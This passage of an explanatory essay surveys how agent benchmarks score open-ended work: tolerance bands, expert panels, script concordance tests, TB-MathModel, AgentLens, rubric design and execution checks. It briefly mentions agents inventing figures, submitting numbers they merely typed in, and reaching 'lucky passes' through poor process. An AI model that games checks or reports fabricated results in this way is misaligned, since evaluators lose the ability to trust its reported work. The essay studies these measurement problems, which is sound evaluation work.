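For a human comparison, Ho and colleagues asked two geoscientists who had never used GEOS to write a deck for one of the easier tasks, in which carbon dioxide displaces brine. They got the same introductory material as the agent and a filtered copy of GEOS's source files. After an hour, their decks scored 0.540 and 0.527. Those scores mostly reflect the time limit, because the deck needs two files and both geoscientists had finished only the first. On their own, the first files scored 0.812 and 0.781.

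One of them returned to the task without a time limit, finished both files in about three hours and scored 0.931. SIGA reached at least 0.90 in about five minutes, and the plain agent reached 0.751 in about seven. A GEOS developer estimated that an experienced user would need less than half an hour. This comparison covers only one task and two people, so it gives a rough sense of scale but can't rank agents against experts.

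The first file of the three-hour deck scored only 0.689 on its own, lower than the same expert's rushed version, although the whole deck was much closer to the reference. This is probably because the expert divided the material between the two files differently, which doesn't affect the whole-deck score because the files are merged before comparison. Deciding what to merge before scoring is part of normalization, and getting it wrong can penalize a good choice.

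We also can't tell whether the points that the expert (0.069) and the agent lost reflect mistakes or legitimate differences. Two decks with equal scores can be wrong in different ways, or one can be wrong and the other merely different. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that TreeSim measures structure, not physics, and that a deck that scores 0.8 may not run.

### Tolerance bands for numbers

Exact matching is too strict for most quantities. If an analyst estimates a company's gross profit per car, a figure 3% away from the reference is usually as good as the reference. A tolerance band gives full credit to any number within a set distance of the reference.

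Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPWEB-BENCH*, set out detailed bands for research tasks. Each of their 100 tasks is a table in which the agent has to fill in eight facts about each of eight companies or similar entities. The default rules depend on the kind of reference answer:

| Reference answer | Full credit | Half credit |
|---|---|---|
| A ratio or amount of money | Within 10% of the reference | Outside the band, but with the right sign and direction |
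| A percentage | Within 2 percentage points | The same |
| A range | Covers at least 80% of the reference range and explains the method | Covers 30–80%, or gives no method |
| "Not available" | Says so and gives a reason | A wide range with an estimation method |

A precise number gets nothing if the reference is "not available", which discourages agents from inventing figures. Individual cells can have stricter rules.

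The choice between relative and absolute bands makes a big difference. A band of two percentage points allows an error of more than a quarter of the value when the reference is 7%, but 2.5% of the value when the reference is 80%. The half-credit rule also needs an outer limit because, read literally, it gives half marks to any positive figure for a company's revenue, even one a hundred times too large.

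Bands only help if the reference value at their center is correct. Xie and colleagues describe a cell for the gross profit per vehicle of the Chinese carmaker BYD, with a reference value of 38,200 yuan. They explain that a correct answer multiplies the car division's revenue (602 billion yuan) by its margin (20.2%) and divides by 4.27 million vehicles. GPT-5.5 mistakenly used the whole company's revenue (777 billion yuan), and its answer was 34% too low but received half credit.

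These figures can't all be right, since using a larger revenue should raise the result, not lower it. The correct calculation with the published inputs gives about 28,500 yuan, a quarter below the reference. The mistaken calculation gives about 36,800, inside the 10% band. If the published inputs are accurate, the wrong number would get full marks under the rule and the right one would get half. Rerunning the calculation behind each reference value would catch this kind of error.

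Ranges are harder to grade consistently than single numbers. Xie and colleagues had a language model apply the rules and compared its scores with those of two people on 200 cells. Kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.82 overall and above 0.90 for precise values and "not available" answers. Most disagreements were about ranges.

An evaluator could set a tolerance band by asking how large a difference would change a decision or, in simulation, visibly change the result. This takes more work than applying 10% to every setting, but the same percentage difference can barely matter for one setting and ruin the result for another.

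### Scoring structure apart from values

AMBIG-IAC reports separate scores for structure and values, while TreeSim combines them into one number. There are good reasons to keep them separate.

Separate scores help diagnose what an agent gets wrong. Ho and colleagues also tried SIGA on nine tasks for LAMMPS, a program that simulates molecules. A simple program checked whether each script contained the required commands, and a model judge compared the script with a reference and gave it a mark out of 10. All 12 set-ups scored at least 0.976 out of 1 on the first check, but their average marks from the judge ranged from 4.56 to 7.78. The agents' scripts contained nearly all the required commands but often used the wrong values. An average of the two scores would have hidden this. The two problems also need different remedies. Checks for missing pieces helped little here, while notes and documentation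 helped a lot, at least with the weaker of the two models.

Separate scores also help when the brief specifies the structure but not the exact values. *TOMORI* (Wang and Li, 2026) tests agents on audio mixing. Each of its 110 tasks has a reference edit to a music project and three versions of the instruction. In one task, the most explicit version is to raise a certain frequency band on the left main microphone by 1.0 decibel, and the vaguest is to "restore some body" to a hollow sound. A sound engineer could satisfy the vaguest version by raising that band by 0.8 or 1.5 decibels.

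Wang and Li first compute an F1 score over the edits. An edit matches if it changes the same control on the same track in the same direction as a reference edit, by any amount. They then check separately how many values are close to the reference. With explicit instructions, all three agents tested matched most values. With the vaguest instructions, only about a fifth of the settings on a 0-to-1 scale came within 0.01 of the reference. Those instructions don't determine the numbers, so a value far from the reference isn't necessarily wrong. The F1 score also fell, partly because agents added further edits. For one agent, 24 of the 40 imperfect answers to vague instructions contained every reference edit plus extra ones.

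Wang and Li also compare the sound of the agent's mix with that of the reference mix. Their score is the percentage by which the agent reduces the project's original distance from the reference. An agent that changes nothing scores 0%, and one that reproduces the reference sound scores 100%. Average scores fell from about 80% with explicit instructions to about a third with the vaguest. This measure gives credit for reaching the same sound with different edits, which a comparison of project files can't do. But a different sound still scores lower, even if the client would have liked it just as much.

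In *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the most careful rules for separating the two. They gave models the research question and method from each of 300 machine-learning papers and asked for a plan of experiments. A model judge compared each plan with the experiments in the paper. Half of the 30 points are for the plan's structure, which covers the main experiment, the ablations (experiments that remove one component to see what it contributes) and further analyses. The other half are for the concrete datasets, baselines (competing methods) and metrics.

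Three rules keep the halves apart:

- When judging structure, treat names as placeholders. If the paper used the dataset ScanNet++ and the plan uses S3DIS, the structure is unharmed, because both contain 3D scans of indoor spaces.
- Penalize each error once. A poor choice of dataset costs points under datasets and nowhere else.
- Treat different spellings of a name as the same thing.

On average, models scored 2.78 points higher on structure than on concrete choices. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best of them, got 11.8 out of 15 for structure and 6.8 for choices. Liu and colleagues conclude that choosing resources is the bottleneck. That may well be true, but the scoring is also stricter for choices. A plan can earn top marks for structure by improving on the paper, whereas one that includes none of the paper's key datasets gets at most 1 point out of 5 for datasets, even if its alternatives are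 relevant to the task. Researchers often have several suitable datasets to choose from, so some of the gap probably reflects reasonable choices that differ from the paper's.

AMBIG-IAC already scores structure separately from values, but answer A in the slow-database task still loses on both, because "structure" there means Terraform resource types. If names were also treated as placeholders, the reference would describe copies of the database in other regions and something that sends readers to those copies. Answer A fits that description, but answer B doesn't.

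## Scoring against several expert answers

Answer A loses in the slow-database task because the reference contains only one design. Suppose instead that ten engineers solve the task independently. Seven hand in the original reference, and three hand in a multi-region cluster just like answer A. The evaluator now has a panel, and needs a rule for turning ten comparisons into one score. Four rules are common:

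- Best match: compare the answer with each expert's and keep the highest score.
- Mean match: compare the answer with each expert's and average the scores.
- Majority answer: use the commonest expert answer as the only reference.
- Proportional credit: give an option more credit the more experts chose it.

With AMBIG-IAC's structural score, best match gives answer A 1 and answer B 0.83. Both of B's records point at the main database. Mean match puts A ahead by 0.73 to 0.71, because B scores only 0.43 against the expert answers that use the cluster. If two engineers instead of three had chosen the cluster, B would lead by 0.75 to 0.70. The majority rule ignores the cluster answers, so B wins by 0.83 to 0.62.

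Under proportional credit for the whole design, A scores 3/7, or 0.43, and B scores 0 because none of the engineers wired the records the way B did. A working design that none of the ten had thought of would also score 0.

### Two replicas, six or four

The rules also give different results when the answer is a single number. Suppose five experts want 2 replicas and five want 6. Comparing an answer with one expert's number earns a credit of 1 − (*d*/4)², where *d* is the distance between the two.

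| Answer | Credit from experts who want 2 | Credit from experts who want 6 | Mean match | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose the experts split evenly between 2 and 6. Mean match gives its highest score to 4, a compromise that no expert chose, while best match gives its highest score to 2 and 6. Proportional credit also gives full marks to 2 and 6, and it gives nothing to 4. The majority rule produces no winner because the vote is tied, but with one more vote for 2, an answer of 6 would score zero.

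Four replicas could be a sensible compromise between experts who want 2 and experts who want 6. But if the first group expects light traffic and the second expects heavy traffic, both could consider four the wrong answer.

The compromise scores highest because of the shape of the credit curve. With squared distances, mean credit is always highest at the average of the experts' numbers. With a straight line, 1 − *d*/4, every answer from 2 to 6 averages 0.5. With a curve that drops steeply at first, (1 − *d*/4)², the compromise averages 0.25 and each expert's own answer averages 0.5. An evaluator who picks a curve for convenience also decides, perhaps without noticing, how to score compromises.

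Mean match also limits the maximum score on this question to 0.75. An expert who said 2 would get only 0.44 when compared with the other nine, and an agent that always answers 4 would beat every member of the panel. Evaluators who use the mean should therefore report how each expert scores against the rest, so that readers can tell whether a score of 0.6 is poor or better than any human's.

### When each rule is defensible

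Mean match makes sense when the experts are estimating the same quantity and making independent errors, because the middle of their estimates is probably closer to the truth than most of the individual estimates. Mean match makes much less sense when they are choosing between designs, because half of one design plus half of another may not work.

Best-match scoring suits panels in which every expert answer would work on its own. A single faulty reference is a serious problem under this rule, because any answer that copies it gets full marks. Scores also tend to rise as the panel grows, because each answer has more references it could resemble, so scores on tasks with different numbers of experts aren't directly comparable.

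The scorer also has to compare the agent's answer with one whole expert answer at a time. If the experts who want 2 replicas use large servers and those who want 6 use small ones, taking the best match for each setting separately would give full marks to 2 replicas on small servers, which no expert chose.

The majority rule is reasonable when a question has one right answer and experts occasionally slip. When the experts hold different views, it counts the minority view as an error. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* applied this rule to 160 chatbot answers about orthodontic treatment, and 92 of them matched the majority of the experts. The researchers coded 49 of the 68 mismatches as safety concerns and found no such concern in the other 19.

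Accepting more than one answer can raise scores considerably. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* compared models' choices with those of a panel of breast-cancer experts. In 54–64% of cases, the models chose the option that most of the experts preferred. They chose one of the panel's top two options in 77–89% of cases, excluding questions with only two options. Some of that increase is automatic, because two accepted answers are easier to match than one.

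### The script concordance test

Medical educators have long used proportional credit in the script concordance test, which examines how people interpret new clinical information when the diagnosis or treatment is uncertain. The "script" is a doctor's organized knowledge of an illness. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) recommends the test for real-life situations that other tests don't measure adequately.

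*Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory et al., 2018) gives a typical question. A 63-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with weakness on her left side. The examinee is thinking of a stroke, then learns that she uses a vaginal estrogen cream every day. The examinee rates how this information affects the stroke hypothesis, from −2 (ruled out or almost ruled out) to +2 (certain or almost certain), with 0 for no effect.

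Experts answer the same questions, and their answers become the scoring key:

credit = number of experts who chose the option / number who chose the commonest option

If nine of 15 experts answer 0, four answer +1 and two answer −1, an examinee gets 1 point for 0, 0.44 for +1, 0.22 for −1 and nothing for the extreme answers. Unlike mean match, this method always makes full marks possible. But it gives a question the experts barely agree on as much weight as one they all answer the same way.

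The main argument for the test is that scores rise with training. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, 13 general practitioners averaged 70.4 and 105 students averaged 64.9. Fourth-year students outscored third-year students, 68.9 to 64.0. The gap between training levels was much larger on a radiation-oncology test that Lubarsky and colleagues reanalyzed, where residents averaged 71.2 and clerks (medical students on hospital placements) averaged 51.6.

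*Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores* (Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage, 2013) makes three criticisms of this way of scoring and concludes that it "cannot be recommended".

The scoring key can be illogical. Suppose seven experts think a finding makes the diagnosis less likely (−1), five think it makes it more likely (+1), and none thinks it has no effect (0). An examinee who answers +1 gets 5/7, or 0.71, of the credit, even though the seven experts think the opposite. An examinee who answers 0 is closer to the majority's answer but gets no credit.

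The second criticism concerns reliability. Studies had mostly reported coefficient alpha, which reflects how consistently a test's questions rank examinees. They had generally not examined how much scores would change with a different panel or if the same people retook the test.

The third is the most damaging. Answers near the middle of the scale earn more credit on average than the extremes, which gives cautious examinees an advantage unrelated to clinical reasoning. Lineberry and colleagues reanalyzed one test and found that someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the real examinees.

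Lubarsky and colleagues replied that this test had a panel of only eight experts, and that high-stakes tests need at least 15 for stable scores. They repeated the analysis on three tests with panels of 16 to 42. Answering 0 to every question scored 0.7, 1.7 and 2.2 standard deviations below the average examinee. The effect was weaker than Lineberry and colleagues had found, but with a pass mark two standard deviations below the mean, an examinee who answered 0 throughout would still pass two of the three tests.

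Real examinees didn't seem to use the trick, since only about a quarter of their answers were 0. Clerks, residents and experts also spread their answers over the scale in much the same way, so answering style probably doesn't explain why scores rise with training.

Lubarsky and colleagues suggest limiting the number of questions for which the panel's most common answer is 0. On the radiation-oncology test, reducing these to under 7% of the questions lowered the all-0 score to more than two standard deviations below the mean. However, the test then no longer properly checks whether examinees can recognize irrelevant information.

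Lineberry and colleagues' own remedy is a three-point scale, according to *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*. But Lubarsky and colleagues found that random guessing scored 8 to 15 points higher on a three-point scale than on a five-point one.

It is also unclear how much proportional credit adds. *The psychometric properties of five scoring methods* (2005) compared two panel-based methods with three that accept only a single best answer and, according to Lubarsky and colleagues, found few differences in how well they performed. The recent training study *Pain Management in Older Adults* treats its scores as agreement with the pooled opinion of 13 geriatricians, not with an external standard.

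Researchers have also given the test to language models. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* used 750 questions from ten datasets and compared four models with more than 1,500 students and doctors. GPT-4o scored highest of the models at 63.6%, ahead of the reasoning model o1-preview at 58.5%. The models matched or beat students on several of the tests but didn't reach the level of senior residents. All four models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about how current models would do.

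AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that the researchers blamed these results on overconfidence, and ICT&health's *Study* adds that models overrated trivial details. An overconfident model picks extreme answers, which the scoring key penalizes anyway, so part of the deficit may come from how the models used the scale. But overrating trivial details is a real clinical failing, and it shows up in the questions that Lubarsky and colleagues propose to cut.

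### TB-MathModel: 99 papers for 18 problems

*Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies mean match to agents. Its benchmark, TB-MathModel, has 18 problems from the 2023–2025 rounds of two mathematical modeling contests for students, the Chinese CUMCM and the international MCM. The problems include designing a field of solar mirrors, planning crops and managing tourism in Juneau. Teams choose their own assumptions and methods, so good entries can reach different numbers.

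The agent gets the original problem, its data and figures, and four hours in a terminal without internet access. It submits a single results file. A template names the file's fields but doesn't show which ones are scored. The score depends only on numbers from the problem's final question, between two and six per task and 60 across all tasks.

Wu and colleagues collected all 99 available papers that had won the contests' Outstanding award for these problems. Of these, 94 contained usable numbers. The panels range from one paper to 18, with a median of four. The score of an agent's answer *m* is:

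score(*m*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *R*(*m*, *p*)

Here *n* is the number of usable papers for the task, and *R*(*m*, *p*) is the weighted closeness of *m* to paper *p*, counting only the fields that *p* reports. Every paper counts equally, so a number has more influence when it is the only usable one in its paper than when it is one of six.

Scoring an agent only by its distance from a reference would penalize it for doing better than the experts. If the reference plan earns 40 million yuan and the agent's earns 42 million, the agent would lose marks for the extra 2 million. Wu and colleagues therefore score numbers differently depending on what counts as better. When higher is better, anything at or above the reference gets full credit. For costs, anything at or below it does. Other numbers have a target to approach or must match exactly.

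A one-sided score can't distinguish a better plan from one that ignores a constraint. In the crop problem, the winning paper's constraints contradict each other, so Wu and colleagues calculated their own reference. It is an exact optimum of 58.7 million yuan when surplus crops sell at half price. In their case study, the reported results were 66.5 million for GPT-5.5 and 70.4 million for DeepSeek. No plan can beat an exact optimum under the same constraints, so both plans must rest on different assumptions or violate a constraint.

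The benchmark does check feasibility separately. Every task has a gate that sets the score to zero if the answer violates certain conditions. For example, the solar field must have a rated power of at least 60 megawatts, and its mirrors must stand between 2 and 6 meters high. The gates rejected seven answers, four of them for the solar field.

A second layer turns such conditions into 624 small statements for the proof checker Lean, to guard against mistakes in the gate's arithmetic. Neither layer can be used to verify that a mirror field would produce the power the agent reports unless someone reruns the physics calculations.

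Each model attempted all the tasks three times:

| Model | Mean score ± standard deviation (%) | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.58 ± 2.93 | $246.41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63.11 ± 1.33 | $272.80 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 59.81 ± 1.25 | $2.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.75 ± 1.55 | $99.37 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.23 ± 1.12 | $23.26 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.78 ± 1.30 | $28.15 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 52.66 ± 1.17 | $8.30 |

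Wu and colleagues don't claim that adjacent entries in this table differ significantly. The best model's score of 65% also doesn't mean that it is about two-thirds as good as a winning team. Where the papers disagree about a number that is scored by its closeness to a target, no answer can match them all, so 100% may be out of reach. Wu and colleagues also don't report how a typical winning paper would score against the others.

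GPT-6 Astra averaged 82.9% on the Chinese problems but 46.2% on the international ones. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the international problems being more open. They also acknowledge that many low scores come from differences in units or scope. For instance, the Juneau reference has a sustainability score of 1.007, while Fable 5.1 reported 79.1 on a scale from 0 to 100. The template didn't specify a range, so neither is wrong. Excluding two numbers in other tasks that had no comparable unit raised every model's average, by up to 2.62 points.

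### Tennis and the dragon dance

One international problem is about momentum in tennis, the idea that a player who is winning points becomes more likely to win the next. Ten of the 11 winning papers found support for it. The other, which Wu and colleagues had originally used as their only reference, did not. An agent that agrees with the majority scores 0.909, and one that agrees with the dissenting paper scores 0.091. Under the original single reference, the second agent would have scored higher.

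Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to which valid statistical test an agent chooses, not to the quality of its modeling. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 each averaged 36.4% on this task, the score for matching the majority answer in one run out of three. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek averaged 9.1%, which is consistent with matching the minority answer in all three runs. In most runs, then, the models disagreed with most of the winning teams, but the number of teams that gave an answer doesn't establish whether it is correct.

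Wu and colleagues write that they exclude such split tasks from headline rankings, but the averages in their main table include this one. Excluding it shrinks GPT-6 Astra's lead over DeepSeek from 4.8 points to 3.5. Changing a single yes-or-no verdict in one of a model's three runs moves its overall average by 1.5 points, about the gap between the top two models.

In the dragon-dance problem, the experts' disagreement has a simpler cause, which is an error in the reference paper. Performers carry a long chain of benches along a winding path, and some of the handles move faster than the head. The task is to find the highest head speed at which no handle exceeds 2 meters per second. The reference paper gave 1.406 meters per second, but the correct answer is 1.246. At 1.406, one handle would reach 2.257 meters per second. The team missed this peak, which occurs at 14.48 seconds, because they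 had checked only whole seconds.

Of the models Wu and colleagues tested, twelve gave the correct answer and scored 49.82%, while two gave the paper's wrong answer and scored 100%. They found the error with their feasibility check, which multiplies the head speed by the ratio of the fastest handle's speed to the head's, and then corrected the reference.

Scoring against a panel hasn't fully solved the problem. In the final results, all four models with published task scores got 83.4% on the dragon dance, including two whose answers agree with the corrected reference to six decimal places. The most likely reason is that some of the other winning papers also contain wrong numbers, and mean match lowers a correct answer's score for every expert who got the problem wrong. If a problem has one checkable answer, responses should be scored by checking them directly, not by how well they match the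 experts' answers.

### Several routes to one solution

A panel can also consist of routes to a solution, which helps when evaluators want to grade the transcript of an agent's run as well as the outcome. A single reference route is a poor guide because two engineers can fix the same bug by taking steps in a different order or making changes in different places.

*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 283 graduate-level science and engineering problems with diagrams. A program compares each step of a model's reasoning with the steps of a reference solution. For problems with several reference solutions, the same reasoning could score very differently depending on which one the program used, so the benchmark uses the solution that best matches the reasoning. Experts accepted an extra solution only if it was correct and took a substantially different route.

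In one problem, two masses rotate about a point and the model has to find their angular momentum. One reference solution calculates each mass's contribution directly, and the other uses an inertia tensor, a table of numbers that describes how mass is distributed around the point. GPT-5.4, paired with an image generator, used the first method and Gemini 3.1 Pro used the second. Both got the right answer, but they scored only 0.65 and 0.70 against the closer reference. Even with two references, the models lost about a third of the marks to chance differences in how a solution is written or to steps they skipped. Only 72 of the 283 problems have a second solution.

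Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, combine the routes into one reference instead of keeping them separate. They work with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that an agent has to fix, with tests that decide whether the fix works. The references come from other agents' successful runs and not from experts. AgentLens builds them in three steps:

1. Turn each run into a sequence of actions, and label each action as exploring, implementing, verifying or organizing.
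2. Treat equivalent actions as the same, such as two different search commands that look for the same thing.
3. Merge the runs where they share a beginning, and let them branch where they diverge.

The result is like a map of paths from the bug to a working fix. If all five runs start by reading the same file, the map has one node for that action. If three then edit one function and two edit another, the map splits into two branches. AgentLens scores a new run by how well it follows the map and whether it proceeds in a sensible order without repeating failed attempts.

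The merged map can show where a run left the known routes, which a single similarity score can't. But it is slightly worse at telling successful runs from failed ones. The chance that a successful run scores higher than a failed one is 0.766 with the merged map and 0.805 when the program compares the run with each successful run separately and uses the best match.

One part of the score, which measures how many of the map's actions a run includes, may contribute to this. An agent that follows one branch perfectly loses marks for the branches it didn't take. On one task, the map contained 359 actions, but one solution needed only nine steps. Sahoo and colleagues use the best-matching path instead when they sort runs into quality levels.

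AgentLens classified 122 of 1,136 successful runs as "lucky passes", meaning they reached a working fix through a poor process. But 15 of the 122 were sound runs that took an approach missing from the reference. In one, the agent reproduced the bug, fixed it and tested the fix, but scored 37 out of 100 because the run covered only 11% of the reference.

Adding more runs would fill some of these gaps but also make the map more permissive. Sahoo and colleagues chose five runs per task after a pilot study. In a small test on one task, they built maps from ten different selections of runs, merging each in six different orders. The choice of runs accounted for 64% of the variation in how well the scores separated success from failure, and the merging order accounted for the rest.

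Scores also depend on whose runs supply the references. Seven of the eight models scored higher, by up to 3.8 points, when the map could include their own other runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved from third to first when those runs were excluded. The maps can also contain lucky passes, since any successful run qualifies. When Sahoo and colleagues removed lucky passes from the references, the share of successful runs that counted as lucky rose from 8.3% to 9.2%.

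## Stating requirements instead of a model answer

Even a large panel can't recognize a good design that none of its experts thought of. An evaluator can avoid this by listing what the work has to achieve and checking each item, whatever design the agent chose. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) tests agents against both model answers and requirements. On one set of customer-support tasks, an agent passes only if the company's final records match a stored "golden" state, so a correct decision fails if the agent enters it with nonstandard field values. On a second benchmark, agents produce work such as legal memos and financial analyses, and a grader checks it against a list of criteria.

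For the slow-database task, such a list could have five requirements:

| Requirement | Reference | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Terraform can deploy the set-up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. One database accepts writes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. At least one readable copy of the data is in another region | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Every copy receives updates automatically | Yes | Yes | Yes |
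| 5. Read requests from other regions go to a copy, not to the database that accepts writes | Yes | Yes | No |

Answer A, the multi-region cluster, now passes, because no requirement mentions replicas or weighted records. Answer B fails requirement 5, because both its records point at the main database.

If requirement 5 were that every reader must reach the nearest copy, the reference would fail, because weighted records divide users in fixed proportions regardless of location. Evaluators should therefore check the reference against the list before they grade other answers. A user who insisted on replicas would need to add a sixth requirement, and A would then fail for a stated reason.

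B still meets four of the five requirements. With equal credit for each, it would score 0.80, only slightly less than the 0.83 it got for resembling the reference. The list rules B out only if failing requirement 5 is enough to fail the whole task, which depends on how the evaluator combines the criteria.

### Writing a criterion

A list like this is a rubric, a set of criteria written for a task, each judged separately and usually weighted. "The routing is well designed" would be a poor criterion, because graders would have to decide for themselves what good routing is. "Two weighted address records each point to a replica" is easy to check, but it requires the method used in the reference answer. Requirement 5 is specific enough to check without prescribing a method.

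RIFT, a 2026 catalog of eight rubric faults, calls the first mistake "subjective" and the second "misaligned/rigid". *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) applies RIFT to HealthBench Professional, which has 525 medical conversations and 1,135 criteria written by physicians. GPT-5.4 flagged 65% of the criteria as misaligned or rigid, and a majority of five models flagged 56%. These figures justify a closer look at the criteria, but they aren't a reliable fault rate, because no human checked the labels and the models agreed poorly about which criteria were faulty, with an average kappa of 0.08 to 0.30 depending on the fault.

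Another fault is bundling, where one criterion contains several requirements. The usual advice is to make criteria atomic, so that each checks one thing. Dixit and Hosseini tested this by splitting bundled criteria into equal parts and grading the same answers again. Splitting criteria that required "all of the following" raised scores by 18.9 points in the affected conversations, because answers could now earn partial credit. Splitting those that required "at least one of the following" lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, depending on the answering model and the grader. The ranking of the six models didn't change.

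They recommend splitting both kinds, though they concede that the original wording may be what the physician intended. For tasks with many acceptable answers, "at least one of" is often the right wording. Suppose a criterion accepts weighted records, a managed cluster or a global load balancer. Answer A uses one of the three and deserves full credit, but it would get only a third if the criterion were split. Evaluators should generally split requirements that must all hold and keep alternatives together.

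*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) takes atomic criteria furthest. The agent gets a machine-learning paper and has to reproduce its results without the original code. Each paper's rubric is a tree that starts with a broad criterion, such as whether the paper's core contributions have been reproduced. This is divided into individual contributions, then the parts of each contribution, and so on until an expert could check each item in under 15 minutes. The rubrics for the 20 papers contain 8,316 of these lowest-level criteria in total, ranging from 69 to 1,963 per paper.

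Each of these criteria also has a condition of acceptance, which determines what evidence counts:

- A code criterion asks whether the source code appears to implement something correctly.
- An execution criterion asks whether a particular step ran. The judge sees the code and the log.
- A result criterion asks whether the output supports a finding in the paper. The judge sees the files that the run produced, but not the source code.

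The evaluators run the submission on a fresh machine before grading, which separates reproduced results from numbers the agent merely typed in.

Replication means matching the results, so a rubric could consist of result criteria alone. Starace and colleagues added other criteria to reward partial progress. Only 566 of the 8,316 criteria (7%) concern results, although their share of the score depends on the weights.

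Many criteria also specify the method in detail. One requires a network to sort its reward signal into 32 bins. That detail fits here because the task is to replicate a particular method, though it would be rigid in most other tasks. To avoid hiding such details from the agent, the papers' original authors clarified ambiguous points in an addendum that the agent receives. They also reviewed the rubrics, each of which took many tens of hours of work.

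### Points, penalties and must-haves

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores chat answers, but its rubrics have influenced evaluations of both chat answers and agents' work. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the grader decides only whether the answer meets it. Negative criteria describe things an answer shouldn't do. The score is the total points for the criteria met, divided by the maximum positive points, so a conversation can score below zero, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) points out. For example, a rubric might give 7 points for advising a patient to see a doctor and 5 for explaining why, and subtract 8 for recommending a dangerous drug. An answer that gives the advice without the explanation and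 recommends the drug would score (7 − 8)/12, or about −0.08.

Penalties help with open-ended work because experts can often name a serious mistake more easily than they can list every good answer. The exact point values are harder to justify. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench doesn't transparently explain why one criterion counts more than another, and proposes deriving criteria from clinical guidelines instead. Readers can then trace each criterion to its source, but this only works where suitable guidelines exist.

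*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines what each criterion's weight means. Agents write research reports on 101 everyday and technical questions, each with 20 to 43 criteria. A weight of 4 or 5 marks a requirement that a report must meet to avoid being fundamentally flawed, and −4 or −5 marks an error that makes the report harmful or invalidates its reasoning. Smaller weights are for optional strengths and lesser faults. One person drafted each question and rubric, a second negotiated changes, and a third did a final review. The paper calls these people experts because they had strong technical backgrounds and worked on familiar subjects, but they weren't necessarily specialists.

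Sharma and colleagues also tested how to word criteria. Adding a few short examples to each criterion raised agreement between a model judge and human graders by one to three points out of 100. Having a language model expand the criteria lowered agreement by about 20 points. The added words probably changed what the criteria emphasized.

The rubrics in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) have no point values. They contain only must-haves, about four per task, and an agent passes only if it meets them all. Each criterion names a grading target, such as a message or an edited spreadsheet, so an agent can't satisfy a criterion about the spreadsheet by describing the edit in a message. Investment bankers, consultants and lawyers acted out projects lasting five to ten days, then wrote the tasks based on the resulting files. In one of the simpler tasks, the agent has to find a company's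 price-to-earnings ratio, using a share price from one file and earnings from another.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Criteria | Criteria per task | Value of a criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | 20 | 8,316 | 69 to 1,963 | Weight relative to others on the same branch |
| HealthBench | 5,000 | 48,562 | Median 11 | −10 to +10 |
| ResearchRubrics | 101 | 2,593 | 20 to 43 | −5 to +5 |
| APEX-Agents | 480 | About 1,950 | 1 to 10 | All required |

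The scores published with these benchmarks are weak evidence about current agents. The best agent in the original PaperBench results, from April 2025, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%, while the best of three attempts by people who had or were pursuing machine-learning doctorates scored 41.4% after 48 hours. The best research agent on ResearchRubrics scored 67.7% in November 2025. In January 2026, the best agent on APEX-Agents passed 24.0% of tasks and met 39.5% of the criteria on average.

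Researchers don't always use the newer benchmarks in the same form. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) tests agents on APEX-Agents and warns that its scores aren't directly comparable with those on the public leaderboard, where models can reason for longer and run in a later version of the software environment.

### Running the submitted work

A criterion written in words needs someone to interpret it. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that a phrase such as "appropriately recommends urgent care" leaves another judge to decide what is appropriate. When an agent produces a program or a design, evaluators can often run it and measure what it does.

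For requirement 5, an evaluator could deploy each answer, send read requests from machines in several regions and record which database responds. With answer B, every request would reach the main database. The evaluator could run this test without knowing about weighted records or clusters.

Programmers use several such tests, including property tests, which check a rule that must hold for any input. To test a sorting program, for example, the evaluator generates thousands of random lists and checks that each comes back in order with the same items. Many different sorting methods can pass this test. The rule has to be complete, because if the test checked only the order, a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

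A differential test runs two programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs, so the code can be written differently as long as it behaves the same. If the programs format a date differently, the test flags it, and someone has to decide whether the difference matters.

The engineering equivalent is to simulate the submitted design, which the previous section's solar-field benchmark didn't do. *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (Hildenbrand, Diel and colleagues, 2026) recalculated every design. The agent had to design a metamaterial, here a repeating array of small shapes that blocks sound while letting air through. The brief set a maximum depth, a minimum opening and a noise reduction to reach at every frequency in a band.

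The grader had no reference design. It checked the dimensions and then recomputed the sound field on a mesh with elements half the size. It rejected the result if the noise reduction changed, because that meant the agent's mesh had been too coarse. The score was the margin between the target and the weakest reduction anywhere in the band, so a design couldn't pass by performing well at only one frequency.

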